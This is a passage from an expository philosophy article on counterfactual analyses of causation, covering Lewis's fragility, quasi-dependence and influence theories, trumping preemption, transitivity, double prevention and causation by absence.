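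There may also be no fact about how much an event can vary and still be the same event. Collins and colleagues imagine a conversation between Billy and Suzy that lasts from noon until half past twelve. Would the same conversation have occurred if they had talked about something else, or an hour later, or a hundred miles away? Lewis agreed that such questions have no determinate answer. He called this a big problem for counterfactual analyses, apart from preemption, because they rely on what would have happened if an event had not occurred.

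Extreme fragility also produces far too many causes. Suppose one member of an eight-man firing squad refuses to shoot and the other seven kill the prisoner. An eighth bullet would have made his death slightly different, so if his death was fragile, it depended on the refusal, and the soldier who did not shoot helped to cause it. Or suppose a poison works more slowly on a full stomach. Then the dinner the victim ate first counts as a cause of his death, since without it he would have died sooner and in a different manner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Jonathan Bennett's example of December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett held that the rain caused the delay but not the fire, but a fragile February fire would depend on the rain.

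Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's, which slightly changes how the bottle shatters. If the shattering is perfectly fragile, meaning that any change in how it happened would make it a different event, then it depends on Billy's throw as well as Suzy's. The definition therefore wrongly counts his throw as a cause.

We might ignore such tiny differences, much as we call a box empty even if it has a little dust in it. Lewis thought this would be enough if preempting causes always made a larger difference. But if Billy's rock is very similar to Suzy's and close behind it, her throw may also make only a tiny difference to the shattering. A fixed threshold that excludes every irrelevant event might then exclude her throw too.

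### Defences of fragility

Williamson replied to both of Lewis's objections in *Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality* (2019), published in an undergraduate philosophy journal. He suggests that people call a delayed concert the same concert for convenience, without thinking much about the metaphysics of events. If pressed by philosophers, a conductor might concede that it would technically have been a different concert. Williamson also argues that the 1973 definition already counted too many things as causes. A smoker without lungs would not have had lung cancer, so the lungs count as a cause of it, and because causation is transitive, so do the smoker's grandparents.

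Zolotarev (2026), in *A Critical Reply to Williamson's "Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality"*, answers that having lung cancer includes having lungs, so the two are not distinct and neither can cause the other under Lewis's definition. Remote ancestors seem less strange as causes once we have checked each step connecting them to the cancer. Zolotarev concedes that the 1973 definition counts the oxygen in the air as a cause of a fire, which he finds spurious, but Lewis wanted to include such background conditions. More importantly, Zolotarev argues that extreme fragility does not solve the problem it was introduced for. The 1973 definition implied that neither child's throw was a cause, and adding extreme fragility makes it imply that both were.

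So a defender of fragility needs a less extreme version. McDonnell (2015), in *Events and Their Counterparts*, proposes one in which an event's fragility varies with context. On his view, each event occurs in only one possible world but has counterparts in others, and context determines which events count as its counterparts. In his example, it sounds right to say that tension caused the tennis player John McEnroe to serve awkwardly, but wrong to say that it caused him to serve, although there was only one serve. When we describe it as an awkward serve, a relaxed serve in another world doesn't count as a counterpart, so the awkward serve depends on the tension. When we describe it just as a serve, a relaxed serve does count, and the dependence disappears.

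McDonnell thinks that the context of a late-preemption story can make the shattering fragile in a similar way. If shatterings a tenth of a second apart count as different events in that context, but the effects of Billy's gravity are ignored, then Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's isn't. This largely answers the charge of a double standard, because Lewis himself allowed us to treat an event as more fragile on some occasions than on others. The drawback is that the truth of a causal claim can then depend on how someone describes the effect. McDonnell leaves open whether the causal facts themselves vary in this way.

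Some experimental evidence supports this approach. *A question of detail* (2021) reports experiments on preemption in which people's counterfactual judgments matched their choice of the actual cause when the counterfactuals concerned the specific event as it happened. The two differed only when the counterfactuals were less specific. This suggests that treating effects as fragile is more natural than Lewis thought, at least when people are asking about causes.

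The same standard does not work for causes, however. If Suzy's throw were equally fragile, it would count as not occurring if she had thrown a moment later, and the bottle would still have shattered in much the same way. But the but-for test is meant to consider what would have happened if she had not thrown at all. *The Non-occurrence of Events* (2016) argues that a simple counterfactual analysis should use different standards for the non-occurrence of causes and of effects. This double standard differs from the one Lewis complained of and has a better justification, since the test needs it to rule out cases where Suzy merely throws at a slightly different time.

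Even so, Collins and colleagues describe a case that no degree of fragility can handle. In a version with the rocks, the children throw identical rocks at the same moment, and Suzy's rock slows Billy's by a tenth of a second. Without her throw, his rock would have arrived at exactly 1.0 seconds and shattered the bottle in the same way. The shattering's time and manner therefore do not depend on her throw, although her rock is the one that hits the bottle. Collins and colleagues add that the slowing could also keep the effect from depending on any stage of the successful process, which would rule out a chain of dependence.

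This would take a remarkable coincidence, but it is still easy to say whose rock broke the bottle. A defender of fragility could insist that Billy's rock would have produced a different shattering simply because a different rock would have caused it. But that would make the definition of causation circular, because we would need to know what caused an event to know which event it was.

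## Did Lewis's own repairs work?

Lewis repaired his definition twice. In 1986 he proposed judging the process leading from Suzy's throw to the shattering by how the same process goes when Billy is absent, and he called the resulting relation quasi-dependence. By 2000 he thought this was a bad idea, and he replaced dependence with a broader relation, influence, which concerns when and how an event occurs as well as whether it does.

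### Quasi-dependence

In a variant of the case, Billy stays at home. Suzy throws exactly as before, and her rock follows the same path and shatters the bottle at 1.0 seconds. The shattering now depends on her throw, because no second rock is on its way. Apart from the negligible pull of Billy's rock on hers, nothing between her hand and the glass differs from the original case. If her throw caused the shattering when she was alone, it is hard to see how the presence of another rock behind hers could stop it from being a cause.

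This reasoning assumes that whether a process is causal depends only on the laws of nature and on the intrinsic character of the process, meaning what the process is like in itself, whatever is going on around it. Collins gives an exact statement of the resulting theory. Call one process an isonomic duplicate of another if the two match in all their intrinsic properties and occur under the same laws. Then:

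- an event e quasi-depends on an event c if the actual process from c to e has an isonomic duplicate, perhaps in another possible world, in which the counterpart of e depends counterfactually on the counterpart of c;
- a causal chain is a sequence of actual events, each of which either depends or quasi-depends on the one before; and
- c is a cause of e if and only if a causal chain leads from c to e.

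Suzy's throw passes this test, but Billy's fails. In any process where a shattering depends on his throw, his rock hits an intact bottle. His rock never did that, so no such process duplicates what actually happened.

The theory has to restrict what counts as a process, as Collins shows with a row of dominoes. When the whole row stands, the fall of the last domino depends on the fall of the second. In another case, only the first two and the last two dominoes are present. Someone topples the first, which knocks over the second, and later pushes the second-last by hand so that it hits the last. With the right timing, the falls of the second and last dominoes exactly match those in the full row. If these two falls alone made up a process, the last domino's fall would quasi-depend on the second's, even though the second's had nothing to do with it. So a process must include all the intermediate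 steps.

Even that is not enough if the laws are slightly different. In the longer version of *Causation as Influence*, published in 2004, Lewis imagines laws under which flying objects sometimes make small random jumps. If the two rocks are exactly alike, then Billy's throw, the flight of his rock almost to the bottle, the impact of Suzy's rock, and the shattering together duplicate a process in which Billy throws alone and his rock jumps the last few inches. In that process the shattering depends on his throw, so in the actual case it quasi-depends on his throw. Ruling out these events because they involve two rocks, and so aren't a single process, requires explaining why one rock's flight is a single process. The obvious explanation is that each stage causes the next, but that would be circular in a definition of causation.

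### Trumping

The only reason Lewis gave for abandoning quasi-dependence in 2000 was a new kind of preemption, which Schaffer had described in *Trumping Preemption* (2000). Lewis illustrated it with a story he credited to Bas van Fraassen. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers hear both orders and advance, knowing that they must obey the superior officer if orders conflict. Either order would have been enough without the other, but Lewis thought it clear that the major's order trumps the sergeant's and that the soldiers advance because of it.

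Quasi-dependence wrongly counts the sergeant as a cause along with the major. It could exclude Billy only because his rock never struck the bottle, whereas the process from the sergeant's order to the advance is complete. The soldiers hear his order, understand it, and do what he ordered. In a comparison case where the major keeps quiet, the same process occurs under the same laws, and the advance depends on the sergeant's order. The advance therefore quasi-depends on his order in the actual case.

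A defender of quasi-dependence can reply that the causal process from the sergeant's order is incomplete after all. Perhaps hearing a major puts a block in a soldier's brain that stops the sergeant's order from getting as far as it otherwise would. Lewis admitted that this might be so, but answered that nobody knows whether it is, and that a case without any block is at least possible.

Bernstein, in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, argues that trumping looks like a separate category only when the details are left vague. Her example is a safe with a time lock that responds at midnight to the first lock command of the day. One remote control sends a command at 6 a.m. and another sends one at noon. If the first command disables any later one, the case is early preemption with a hidden cut-off. If both commands remain active until midnight, when the safe checks which came first, each arrives intact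 and is sufficient to lock the safe, and only the timestamp rule gives the earlier one priority. Bernstein classes this second case as an asymmetric kind of overdetermination, in which the later command is still "a funny sort of cause". Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, also sees little reason to treat trumping as preemption.

If they are right, counting the sergeant's order as a cause is no longer clearly a mistake. But Bernstein's classification is less convincing in another of her examples. Suzy and Billy both apply for the last place on a course, she at 6 a.m. and he at noon, and at midnight the computer checks the timestamps and enrols Suzy. It would be strange to say that Billy's request helped to fill the place. One could instead say that the check cuts off his request at the last possible step.

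Schaffer used magic to rule out every hidden cut-off. The laws in his story require that what happens at midnight match the first spell of the day. At noon Merlin casts a spell to turn a prince into a frog, at six Morgana casts the same spell, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. The spells act directly across the gap in time, so there are no intermediate events to cut off. Merlin's spell seems to be the only cause. But by Lewis's rule about far-fetched cases, this story should carry little weight against a theory that does well on ordinary ones. Collins disagrees because, for all we know, some actual causes work the same way, and the magic only makes the structure easier to see.

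One of Lewis's later reasons is double prevention, in which an event prevents something that would itself have prevented the effect. This reason doesn't rely on examples involving magic or on assumptions about soldiers' brains. Suppose billiard ball 1 collides with ball 2, and ball 3 collides with ball 4. Without the first collision, ball 1 would have hit ball 3 and kept it from colliding with ball 4, so the second collision depends on the first. But if a piece of chalk had been lying where it would have stopped ball 1 anyway, the second collision would not depend on the first, although both collisions would be just as they were. Whether the first collision causes the second therefore depends on the surroundings. Also, no process runs from one collision to the other, so a comparison case has no process to duplicate.

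This is a serious problem for quasi-dependence because double prevention is common. Anyone who accepts that the first collision causes the second has to give up the premise that causation is intrinsic, as Lewis did. Ned Hall kept a version of the premise in his blueprint strategy, which Collins describes as a more sophisticated descendant of quasi-dependence, but Hall had to give up the claim that dependence between distinct events is always enough for causation. Williamson also thinks the correct theory must respect the intrinsic character of causal processes, and he recommends going back to quasi-dependence whether or not events are fragile.

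### From dependence to influence

Lewis's second repair began with an amendment that L. A. Paul proposed in 1998. In her version, e causally depends on a distinct event c if, without c, e would have occurred later or not at all. Causation is again a chain of such dependences. Suzy's throw is then a cause, since without it the bottle would have shattered at 1.1 seconds instead of 1.0, but Billy's isn't, since the bottle would have shattered no later without it.

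The amendment keeps the benefit of fragile events but drops the awkward claim that a slightly later shattering would have been a different event. It puts the exact time in the counterfactual instead, so the event itself can be as robust as people ordinarily take it to be.

Lewis thought the amendment should treat delaying like hastening. As it stood, an event that hastened an effect was a cause, but one that delayed it was not. Paul agreed to replace "later than" with "at a different time from". Lewis's example was Ned Kelly, the Australian outlaw who was captured wounded, treated by doctors and later hanged. The doctors delayed his death, and Lewis counted their treatment, along with the work of the judge and the hangman, as a joint cause of the death he actually died. Lewis thought people resist this because a delayer often prevents an early version of an event and so causes a later one,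 and people who feel they must choose between "prevented" and "caused" will say "prevented".

Lewis saw nothing special about time, so he also counted differences in how an event occurs. On this version, e depends on c if, without c, e would not have occurred, or would have occurred at a different time or in a different way.

That still assumes a distinction between an event happening differently and not happening at all, a distinction Lewis believed people had never settled. He avoided it by introducing alterations. An alteration of e is a very fragile event that is either a version of e or a similar event distinct from e, and we don't have to say which. The shattering at exactly 1.0 seconds, with that exact pattern of cracks, is one alteration, and the shattering that Billy's rock would have produced is another. Lewis could now say that e depends on c if the alteration of e that actually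 occurred would not have occurred without c.

Billy's throw still has a tiny gravitational effect on which alteration occurs, and no fixed threshold will exclude it if Suzy's throw has only a tiny effect too. Lewis therefore compared the two effects. Hers may be much larger than his even if both are small, and people may describe this large difference in degree as if it were all or nothing. If Billy's throw had about as much effect as hers, Lewis would have counted it as a joint cause.

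### Altering the cause

So far only the effect has alterations. But it is just as unclear what it takes for a cause not to occur, a problem that Lewis had dealt with by imagining the cause removed completely. In 2000 he found it better to consider many ways in which the cause might have differed. An event c influences a distinct event e, where both actually occur, if and only if:

- there is a substantial range of alterations of c, written c₁, c₂ and so on, which includes the actual one and none that is too distant from it;
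- there is a corresponding range of alterations of e, written e₁, e₂ and so on, which are not all the same; and
- if c₁ had occurred, e₁ would have occurred; if c₂ had occurred, e₂ would have occurred; and so on.

Lewis compared this to finding out how a strange machine works by wiggling one part at a time and watching what else moves. We can't wiggle past events, but we can learn from true counterfactuals what would have moved if we had. The old kind of dependence, which concerns only whether e occurs, is still a simple case, with just two different alterations of e.

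The table applies the definition to the bottle example, changing one throw at a time and leaving the other as it was. With neither throw changed, Suzy's rock arrives at 1.0 seconds and Billy's at 1.1.

| Alteration | Made to Suzy's throw | Made to Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|
| A heavier rock, same speed | The bottle breaks more violently | No noticeable change |
| Thrown 0.05 seconds earlier | It shatters at 0.95 seconds | No noticeable change |
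| Aimed at the neck instead of the side | It breaks from the neck | No noticeable change |
| No throw | Billy's rock breaks it at 1.1 seconds | No noticeable change |
| Thrown 0.2 seconds earlier | It shatters at 0.8 seconds | His rock arrives first and breaks it at 0.9 seconds |

The first three rows show why Lewis no longer had to rely on the brief delay in the fourth. Removing Suzy's throw might make hardly any difference, because Billy's rock is so similar and so close behind, but changing her throw would make a large difference. The last row is awkward for Lewis, who set it aside in a footnote, arguing that an alteration that puts Billy's rock in front is too distant for a comparison of these two throws.

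Influence also separates the officers:

| New order | Given by the major, while the sergeant shouts "Advance!" | Given by the sergeant, while the major shouts "Advance!" |
|---|---|---|
| "Take cover!" | The soldiers take cover | They advance |
| "Retreat!" | They retreat | They advance |
| No order | They advance, as the sergeant orders | They advance |

The officers are on a par in the last row, but the other rows show that the major controls what the soldiers do. The wizards differ in the same way. If Merlin had instead cast a spell to turn a king into a kangaroo, the outcome at midnight would have been different, whereas a different spell from Morgana would have changed nothing.

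Simon Keller changed the story so that the sergeant causes the soldiers' response without controlling it. The soldiers are not perfectly obedient, and they know that the sergeant has a better view of approaching danger. Both officers shout "Retreat!" The soldiers take the sergeant's order as a sign of danger and retreat because of it. But if he had shouted anything else, they would have inferred no danger and obeyed the major. Lewis replied that we can hold fixed the soldiers' thought that this is one of the times to listen to the sergeant. With that thought in place, different orders from him would have produced different responses. The reply works, but it makes the test less independent, since we choose to hold that thought fixed because we already know the soldiers acted on it.

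Lewis still defined causation as a chain, now a chain of influence, because early preemption can block direct influence. In an example he takes from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist wants Jones to act in a certain way. She reads his brain, sees that he will do so anyway, and leaves him alone. If she had read anything else, she would have taken control and produced the same behaviour. So altering Jones's initial brain state would not have altered what he did. But his initial brain state influences the situation just after she decides not to intervene. That situation influences his behaviour, because by then it is too late for her to do anything. These two steps form a chain of influence, so his initial brain state is a cause of his behaviour.

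### A button and a switchboard

Schaffer (2001), in *Causation, influence, and effluence*, argues that an event can cause another without influencing it, and can influence another without causing it. In the paper's example, Pam sits in a room with a single button, Bob sits in another room with a huge switchboard, and Vic is strapped to a chair and covered with electrodes. Pam presses her button, Bob just watches, and Vic is electrocuted. Obviously, Pam's pressing the button caused the electrocution and Bob's watching did not.

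Pam shocks Vic by pressing a button, and how she presses it makes no difference to the shock. In the simplest version, he gets no shock if she doesn't press, so Lewis can still count her as a cause. Schaffer therefore adds a backup, Bob, who will shock Vic if Pam delays by even a millisecond. He also has the wiring of her button finished only at the moment she presses it. If she had pressed earlier, the button wouldn't have worked, and Bob would have delivered the same shock at the same time. The only difference Pam makes is that the shock comes a millisecond earlier than it would have if she had delayed. A dog whose bark startles a sniper into firing a millisecond early makes as much difference to the victim's death, but nobody would call the bark a cause of it.

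A chain of influence from the button to Vic doesn't help, because Schaffer can have Bob's backup process run a millisecond behind the current all the way along Pam's wire. He can remove even that delay by making the button magical. Pam presses it at noon, Bob sets his magic switchboard to the same result at six, and the laws make the first spell of the day take effect at midnight, so Pam has no influence at all. Collins credits Jacob Rosen with the same idea, in a version where Merlin knows only one spell and can cast it only at noon. Unlike the ordinary button case, these magical cases rely on trumping, so a reader whom Bernstein has persuaded can dismiss them.

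Bob's watching raises the reverse problem. If he had moved his hands differently, he could have strengthened the shock, redirected it or added one of his own, so his watching has enormous influence on how Vic is electrocuted. One possible objection is that using the switchboard is too distant an alteration of merely watching. Schaffer replies that we could connect the apparatus to motion detectors, so that Bob could alter the shock just by sticking out his tongue. Another possible objection is that Bob does contribute, by failing to save Vic. Schaffer accepts that a failure to act can be a cause, but he thinks that failing to flip a switch and watching are different events, because Bob's curiosity caused him to watch but didn't cause him to leave the switch alone.

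Lewis could have accepted that Bob's watching is a cause, since he had said that Billy's throw is one too if it made enough difference. Schaffer thinks this would ruin Lewis's account of perception. Suppose someone in a laboratory randomly hallucinates a man who looks just like Bob, and by luck the real Bob has just walked in and could turn any of the dials connected to this person's brain. Bob's presence has plenty of influence on the experience. If influence were enough for causation, it seems the person would count as seeing Bob.

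Schaffer's claim about Pam is more secure than his claim about Bob. Collins finds the claim about Bob less clear because it depends on separating Bob's watching from his omission, and philosophers disagree about how finely to divide what a person does at a time. The claim about Pam doesn't face a similar doubt, because she did something specific that electrocuted Vic.

Michael Strevens published another apparent case of causation without influence in 2003. Sylvie and Bruno fire identical small lead balls at a jar. Bruno aims straight at it, while Sylvie plans to hit it after two ricochets. The balls collide in mid-air and exchange paths exactly, so Sylvie's ball breaks the jar. If she had fired a millisecond later or a degree to one side, the balls would have missed each other and Bruno's would have broken the jar in the same way. Her shot therefore seems to have no influence on the shattering.

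Sungho Choi answered in 2005 that there is a chain of influence from Sylvie's shot to the shattering. If her ball had been slightly heavier or a different shape the instant before the collision, the balls would still have collided, but the collision and the shattering would both have gone differently. Her shot clearly influences the ball at that instant, so it is a cause of the shattering. This seems to be the right yes-or-no verdict, but Lewis wanted influence to come in degrees, and he didn't explain how to measure it along a chain. If a chain has only as much influence as its weakest step, Sylvie's shot is much less of a cause than Bruno's, whose timing and direction both affect the shattering directly. Few people would accept that, since Sylvie's ball broke the jar.

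### Rain, pudding and the missing measure

Influence was also meant to exclude spurious causes. Lewis's remark about negligible differences excludes distant planets, but not the meal in his own earlier example of the poisoned victim who had just eaten. In Collins's version, the meal is a pudding. More pudding would have made the death slower and less would have made it quicker, possibly by hours. Collins thinks the example already showed that influence is not sufficient for causation. Igal Kvart also published counterexamples to the influence theory in 2001.

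Bennett's example of rain that delayed a forest fire is similar to the pudding case. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis has the rain fall in April and protect the forest from lightning in May, and the forest burns in June. Heavier rain might have delayed the fire until July. Lewis had to count the rain as a cause of the fire for the same reason that he counted Kelly's doctors. Bennett once defended the view that hasteners are causes and delayers aren't, but later rejected it. Lewis would explain people's resistance to calling the rain a cause in the same way as before, by saying that the rain prevented a May fire and caused a June one. This explanation is at best partial. People readily say that the rain caused the fire to happen in June instead of May, but they still refuse to say that it caused the fire, even after someone has pointed out that it could have prevented one fire and caused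 another.

The definition also requires a "substantial" range of alterations that are "not too distant", and Lewis offered no measure of either. He hoped that this vagueness would match the vagueness of the ordinary concept, and it doesn't trouble Schaffer either, because he thinks causation itself is vague. Lewis's hope is reasonable for cases where people hesitate, but less so for Suzy and Billy, where nobody hesitates and the verdict still depends on excluding the alteration in which Billy throws 0.2 seconds earlier. Lewis excluded it because it would make Billy's rock the one that breaks the bottle. That is a judgment about what causes what in the altered case, so it can't be part of a general measure of distance in a definition of causation.

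Requiring a minimum amount of influence would not solve the problem either, because Pam's pressing the button is a cause with almost no influence, while Bob's watching, which is not a cause, has more influence than most causes do.

### Other ways to continue the programme

Paul suggested that a cause must both influence its effect and belong to a set of conditions that are sufficient for the effect under the laws of nature. This would exclude backups that happen to have influence. But as Schaffer points out, it doesn't help with Pam's case, because adding a requirement can't make something with no significant influence count as a cause.

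Schaffer thinks both of Lewis's theories leave out the physical connection between cause and effect, which he calls effluence. The current that shocks Vic comes from Pam's button, and the rock that breaks the bottle comes from Suzy's hand. He doesn't rule out a counterfactual analysis of this connection, and he cites attempts by Murali Ramachandran, Paul Noordhof and Michael McDermott, whose *Redundant causation* (1995) had proposed an amendment to Lewis's theory.

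The central idea of Noordhof's 1999 proposal, leaving aside its treatment of chance, is to imagine away the competing events as well as the candidate cause. If neither child had thrown, the bottle would have survived, and if only Suzy had thrown, it would have shattered. So with Billy's throw set aside, the shattering depends on Suzy's. But with Suzy's throw set aside, it also depends on Billy's, so Noordhof adds that everything on which the effect then depends must actually have happened. Without Suzy's throw, the shattering would have depended on Billy's rock hitting the bottle. His rock never hit it, so his throw is not a cause. Noordhof later developed a counterfactual theory at book length in *A Variety of Causes* (2020).

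This excludes Billy without needing a comparison case or a measure of distance. In this simple form, however, it has the same trouble with the soldiers that quasi-dependence has. If we set aside the major's order, the advance depends on the sergeant's shout and on the soldiers' hearing it, both of which happened.

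## Is a cause of a cause always a cause, and can an absence be one?

Lewis still defined causation in terms of chains in both revisions of his theory, so in every version a cause of a cause is always a cause. Chains let him count the first assassin's taking aim as a cause of the dictator's death, but they also commit him to counting as causes some events that hardly anyone would call causes.

Another reason to want causation to be transitive, unrelated to backups, is that people often defend the claim that c caused e by saying that c caused d and d caused e, as Collins and colleagues point out. If causation were only sometimes transitive, they would also have to show that the links were of the right sort, and it isn't clear that anyone could always tell. Broadbent (2010), in *Causes of causes*, rejects transitivity but accepts that a cause of a cause is usually a cause. For example, a billiards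 player's stroke causes the red ball to go into a pocket by causing the white ball to hit it. Anyone who denies transitivity has to explain why it so often seems to hold.

### Three apparent counterexamples

In an example of Ned Hall's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a boulder comes loose and rolls down a mountain towards a hiker. He sees it coming, ducks, and walks on unhurt. By Lewis's definition, the boulder's fall caused him to walk on, because there is a chain with two links:

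- if the boulder had not come loose, he would not have ducked; and
- if he had not ducked, he would not have walked on, because the boulder would have hit him.

It would be backtracking to say that he would have failed to duck only if there had been no boulder. So the chain holds, even though the boulder did nothing except threaten to stop him.

Douglas Ehring published a different kind of example in 1987. Jones puts potassium salts into a hot fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites flammable material nearby. The salts caused the purple flame, and the purple flame caused the material to ignite. But the salts only changed the flame's colour, and a yellow flame would have ignited the material too.

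In the third example, Jill flips a railway switch, which sends an approaching train down the left track instead of the right. The two tracks merge further on, and the train reaches the station. (Collins and colleagues replace the station with a woman tied to the rails.) If Jill had not flipped the switch, the train would not have been on the left track. If it had not been on the left track a minute later, it would not have reached the station, because under the ban on backtracking we can't suppose that it was on the right track instead. So the flip is a cause of the arrival, though the train would have arrived either way.

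### Do the links match?

L. A. Paul answers the flame example by treating causes and effects as aspects of events rather than whole events. On this view, the salts caused the flame's being purple, and the flame's touching the material caused the ignition. Nothing is both the effect of the salts and the cause of the ignition, so transitivity doesn't apply and the example doesn't refute it.

Cei Maslen reaches a similar result by adding contrasts to causal claims. Putting salts in the fire, rather than leaving them out, caused the flame to be purple rather than yellow. But the presence of a flame, rather than none, caused the material to ignite. The two claims contrast the purple flame with different alternatives, a yellow flame in the first and no flame in the second.

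An example of Judith Thomson's shows that giving up transitivity would not be enough. Suzy lights a firework that explodes with a loud bang and a red light. The light triggers a detector sensitive to that shade of red, and a boy called Zeno covers his ears. Earlier, Billy had added a chemical without which the explosion would have been yellow. Billy's action helped to trigger the detector by way of the explosion. The explosion also made Zeno cover his ears, but only Suzy's action was a cause of that. Someone who rejects transitivity can accept all this but still has to explain the difference between Suzy and Billy. Aspects explain it, because Billy caused the explosion to be red and Zeno reacted to its being loud.

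Even cases of this kind may not all have the same solution. McDonnell (2018), in *Transitivity and proportionality in causation*, calls them mismatches and presents a new one that the standard reply cannot handle. His solution draws on Stephen Yablo's principle that causes should be proportional to their effects, meaning roughly that a cause should include just enough detail to account for the effect.

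Contrasts can plausibly deal with the switch too. The flip caused the train to be on the left track rather than the right, but the arrival depended on its being on the left track rather than on no track at all. Contrasts don't help with the boulder. The boulder caused the hiker to duck rather than stay upright, and ducking rather than staying upright let him walk on. Aspects don't help either, since the movement that the boulder caused is the same one that saved him.

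### Black and Red

Lewis accepted the conclusion that Paul and Maslen tried to avoid. He described the typical counterexample as a conflict between two sides, Black and Red. Black makes a move that would have helped it win if Red had not countered it, but Red counters it and wins. Black's move caused the countermove, and the countermove caused Red's victory. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis concluded that Black's move did cause Red's victory, though he admitted some ambivalence.

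Lewis blames the opposite intuition on three mistakes. First, as with delayers, people may overlook that a move can prevent an early victory and cause a later one. Second, they may confuse type causation with token causation. Falling boulders generally stop hikers, so denying that this boulder caused this hiker to walk on sounds like common sense, but the generalization doesn't settle what happened in this case. Third, they may still expect an effect to depend on its cause. Red would have won without the move, but the dictator would also have died without the first assassin, whom we still count as a cause.

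The charge of confusing types with tokens is more plausible for the boulder than for the switch. Flipping a switch doesn't generally help or hinder a train's arrival when both tracks lead to the same station, yet Collins and colleagues think it is obvious that the flip was not a cause of what happened after the tracks merged. The comparison with the assassins shows that an effect need not depend on its cause, but Lewis also needs to show that every chain of dependence leads from a cause to an effect, and the comparison doesn't establish that. The two cases also clearly differ, since the first assassin's bullet killed the dictator, whereas the boulder contributed nothing to the hiker's progress.

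Lewis also appealed to history, where moves often backfire disastrously. But when a move backfires, the side that made it would usually have done better without it. The defeat then depends on the move, so these examples don't help decide the disputed cases.

It is also doubtful that Lewis needed chains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that quasi-dependence can handle early preemption in a single step, because the dictator's death depends on the first assassin in a comparison case without her partner. Broadbent mentions other theories, on which an event with a backup can still be a cause if the effect would depend on it under some other contingency. He objects to giving up a firm intuition about one case merely to save a theory about another. That seems right, unless the theory is much more successful than Lewis's turned out to be. Broadbent instead proposes an extra necessary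 condition on causation, meant to explain why a cause of a cause is usually a cause but sometimes isn't.

### Double prevention

The hiker kept walking because he ducked, which prevented a collision that would have stopped him. This is double prevention, the pattern that led Lewis to give up the idea that causation is intrinsic. Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that double prevention is a problem for every counterfactual theory.

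In Hall's main example, Suzy is flying a bomber towards an enemy target and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. Billy shoots down a hostile pilot, whom Hall calls Enemy, hundreds of miles from Suzy. She never notices, and she bombs the target as planned. If Billy had not fired, Enemy would have shot her down and the bombing would not have happened. The bombing therefore depends on Billy's shot, so the shot is a cause of it by Lewis's definition.

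This may sound right, because Billy deserves some of the credit, or wrong, because nothing in Billy's fight with Enemy physically affected Suzy. When Hall asked people informally, their opinions varied a lot. So rather than rely on intuitions about the case, he argues that if Billy's shot is a cause, three attractive principles about causation are false.

If causation is transitive, a cause of a cause is always a cause. Suppose Enemy's alarm clock woke him. Without the alarm, he would not have been in the air for Billy to shoot. Without Billy's shot, there would have been no bombing. So if dependence is enough for causation and causation is transitive, the alarm was a cause of the bombing. But the alarm only brought Enemy close enough to threaten Suzy and for Billy to remove that threat.

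Locality is the principle that a series of intermediate causes, unbroken in space and time, connects each cause to its effect. No such series connects Billy's shot to the bombing. One could try to build one out of Enemy's failures to approach Suzy, aim and fire. Hall replies that even if these failures have locations, they are where Enemy would have been, and his path might have crossed only the route Suzy would have taken to avoid him, rather than her actual route.

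The third principle, intrinsicness, conflicts with double prevention, as the billiard-ball example showed. Suppose, in Hall's example, that Enemy was waiting for orders from his base when Billy fired. The bombing depends on Billy's shot if the base would have sent Enemy after Suzy, but not if it would have called him home. Saving intrinsicness would therefore require counting the intentions of Enemy's superiors among the causes of the bombing. Hall finds this ridiculous, because those intentions only explain why Enemy was a threat.

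Philosophers use these principles to repair the but-for test. Lewis's chains rely on transitivity, and quasi-dependence relies on intrinsicness. One response to the counterexamples to transitivity is to deny that double prevention is causation, which would remove many of them at once. Collins and colleagues illustrate this with a bomb that a friend finds outside someone's door and defuses. If the defusing doesn't cause the intended victim to go on living, no causal chain connects the bomb to the victim's later life. But this response doesn't help with the switch, where the train's own movement connects the flip to the arrival.

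### Absences

Denying that double prevention is causation also makes it hard to say that an absence can cause anything. Yet people often treat absences as causes, for example when they say that a lack of food causes hunger.

Lewis extended his theory to absences without treating them as a special kind of event. He called them "bogus entities", because where there is an absence, nothing relevant is there. But an effect can still depend on the truth of a proposition such as "no food arrived", since if food had arrived, there would have been no hunger. Lewis concluded that when an absence is a cause, strictly speaking no thing is the cause, so causation isn't always a relation between two things. D. H. Mellor avoids this result by taking most causes and effects to be facts, which can be negative.

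If absences can be causes, an enormous number of them are. Lewis's example is that an absence of nerve gas in the air is keeping us alive now. If a gardener fails to water someone's flowers and they die, that failure is a cause of the flowers' death. But the flowers would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, so her failure is a cause too. Peter Menzies called this the problem of profligate causation.

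Lewis replied that a true claim may still not be worth making, because it is irrelevant, misleading or already obvious to everyone. This is plausible for the nerve gas, but Collins and colleagues warn that such replies are too easy. Someone could defend the silly theory that every event causes every later event by saying that most of these causal claims are true but odd to mention. Lewis would need to specify which rule of conversation makes it odd to mention the Queen, but he didn't. Some of his critics think the gardener's failure is a cause because watering the flowers was the gardener's job.

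Helen Beebee rejects causation by absence because she thinks causation relates events, and absences aren't events. The gardener's failure to water the flowers can still explain why they died, because watering them would have prevented it, and people easily confuse explaining with causing. This answers Lewis's challenge to his opponents to say why we sometimes call an absence a cause. However, the problem of the Queen seems to arise again for explanation. If the Queen had watered the flowers, that would also have prevented their death, so Beebee still needs a reason why we don't mention the Queen when we explain it.

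Baltimore (2011), in *Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation*, raises a problem only for someone who believes, as Lewis did, that other possible worlds are real. Lewis held that nothing in one world can cause anything in another. Suppose Santa Claus lives in another world. Baltimore's lawn would not have wilted if Santa had watered it, so Santa seems to be causally responsible for its wilting in our world.

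Absences also make it harder to judge cases with backups. In Michael McDermott's example, a fielder catches a ball flying towards a window, but a high, thick wall stands between the fielder and the window. The catch does not seem to prevent the window from breaking. But if we replace the wall with a second fielder who would have caught the ball, people tend to say that the first fielder did prevent it. In both cases the catch causes the ball's absence from the space just beyond the first fielder's hand. Lewis thought that whether this absence then keeps the window intact depends on how seriously we take the possibility of the ball getting past the wall.

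### Two concepts of causation?

Hall's solution is that we use the word "cause" for two different relations. Dependence is simply counterfactual dependence between distinct events. Production is what we have in mind when we say that one event helps to generate another or bring it about. Hall assigns the principles as follows:

| Principle | Dependence | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual dependence is enough for causation | True | False |
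| Absences can be causes and effects | True | False |
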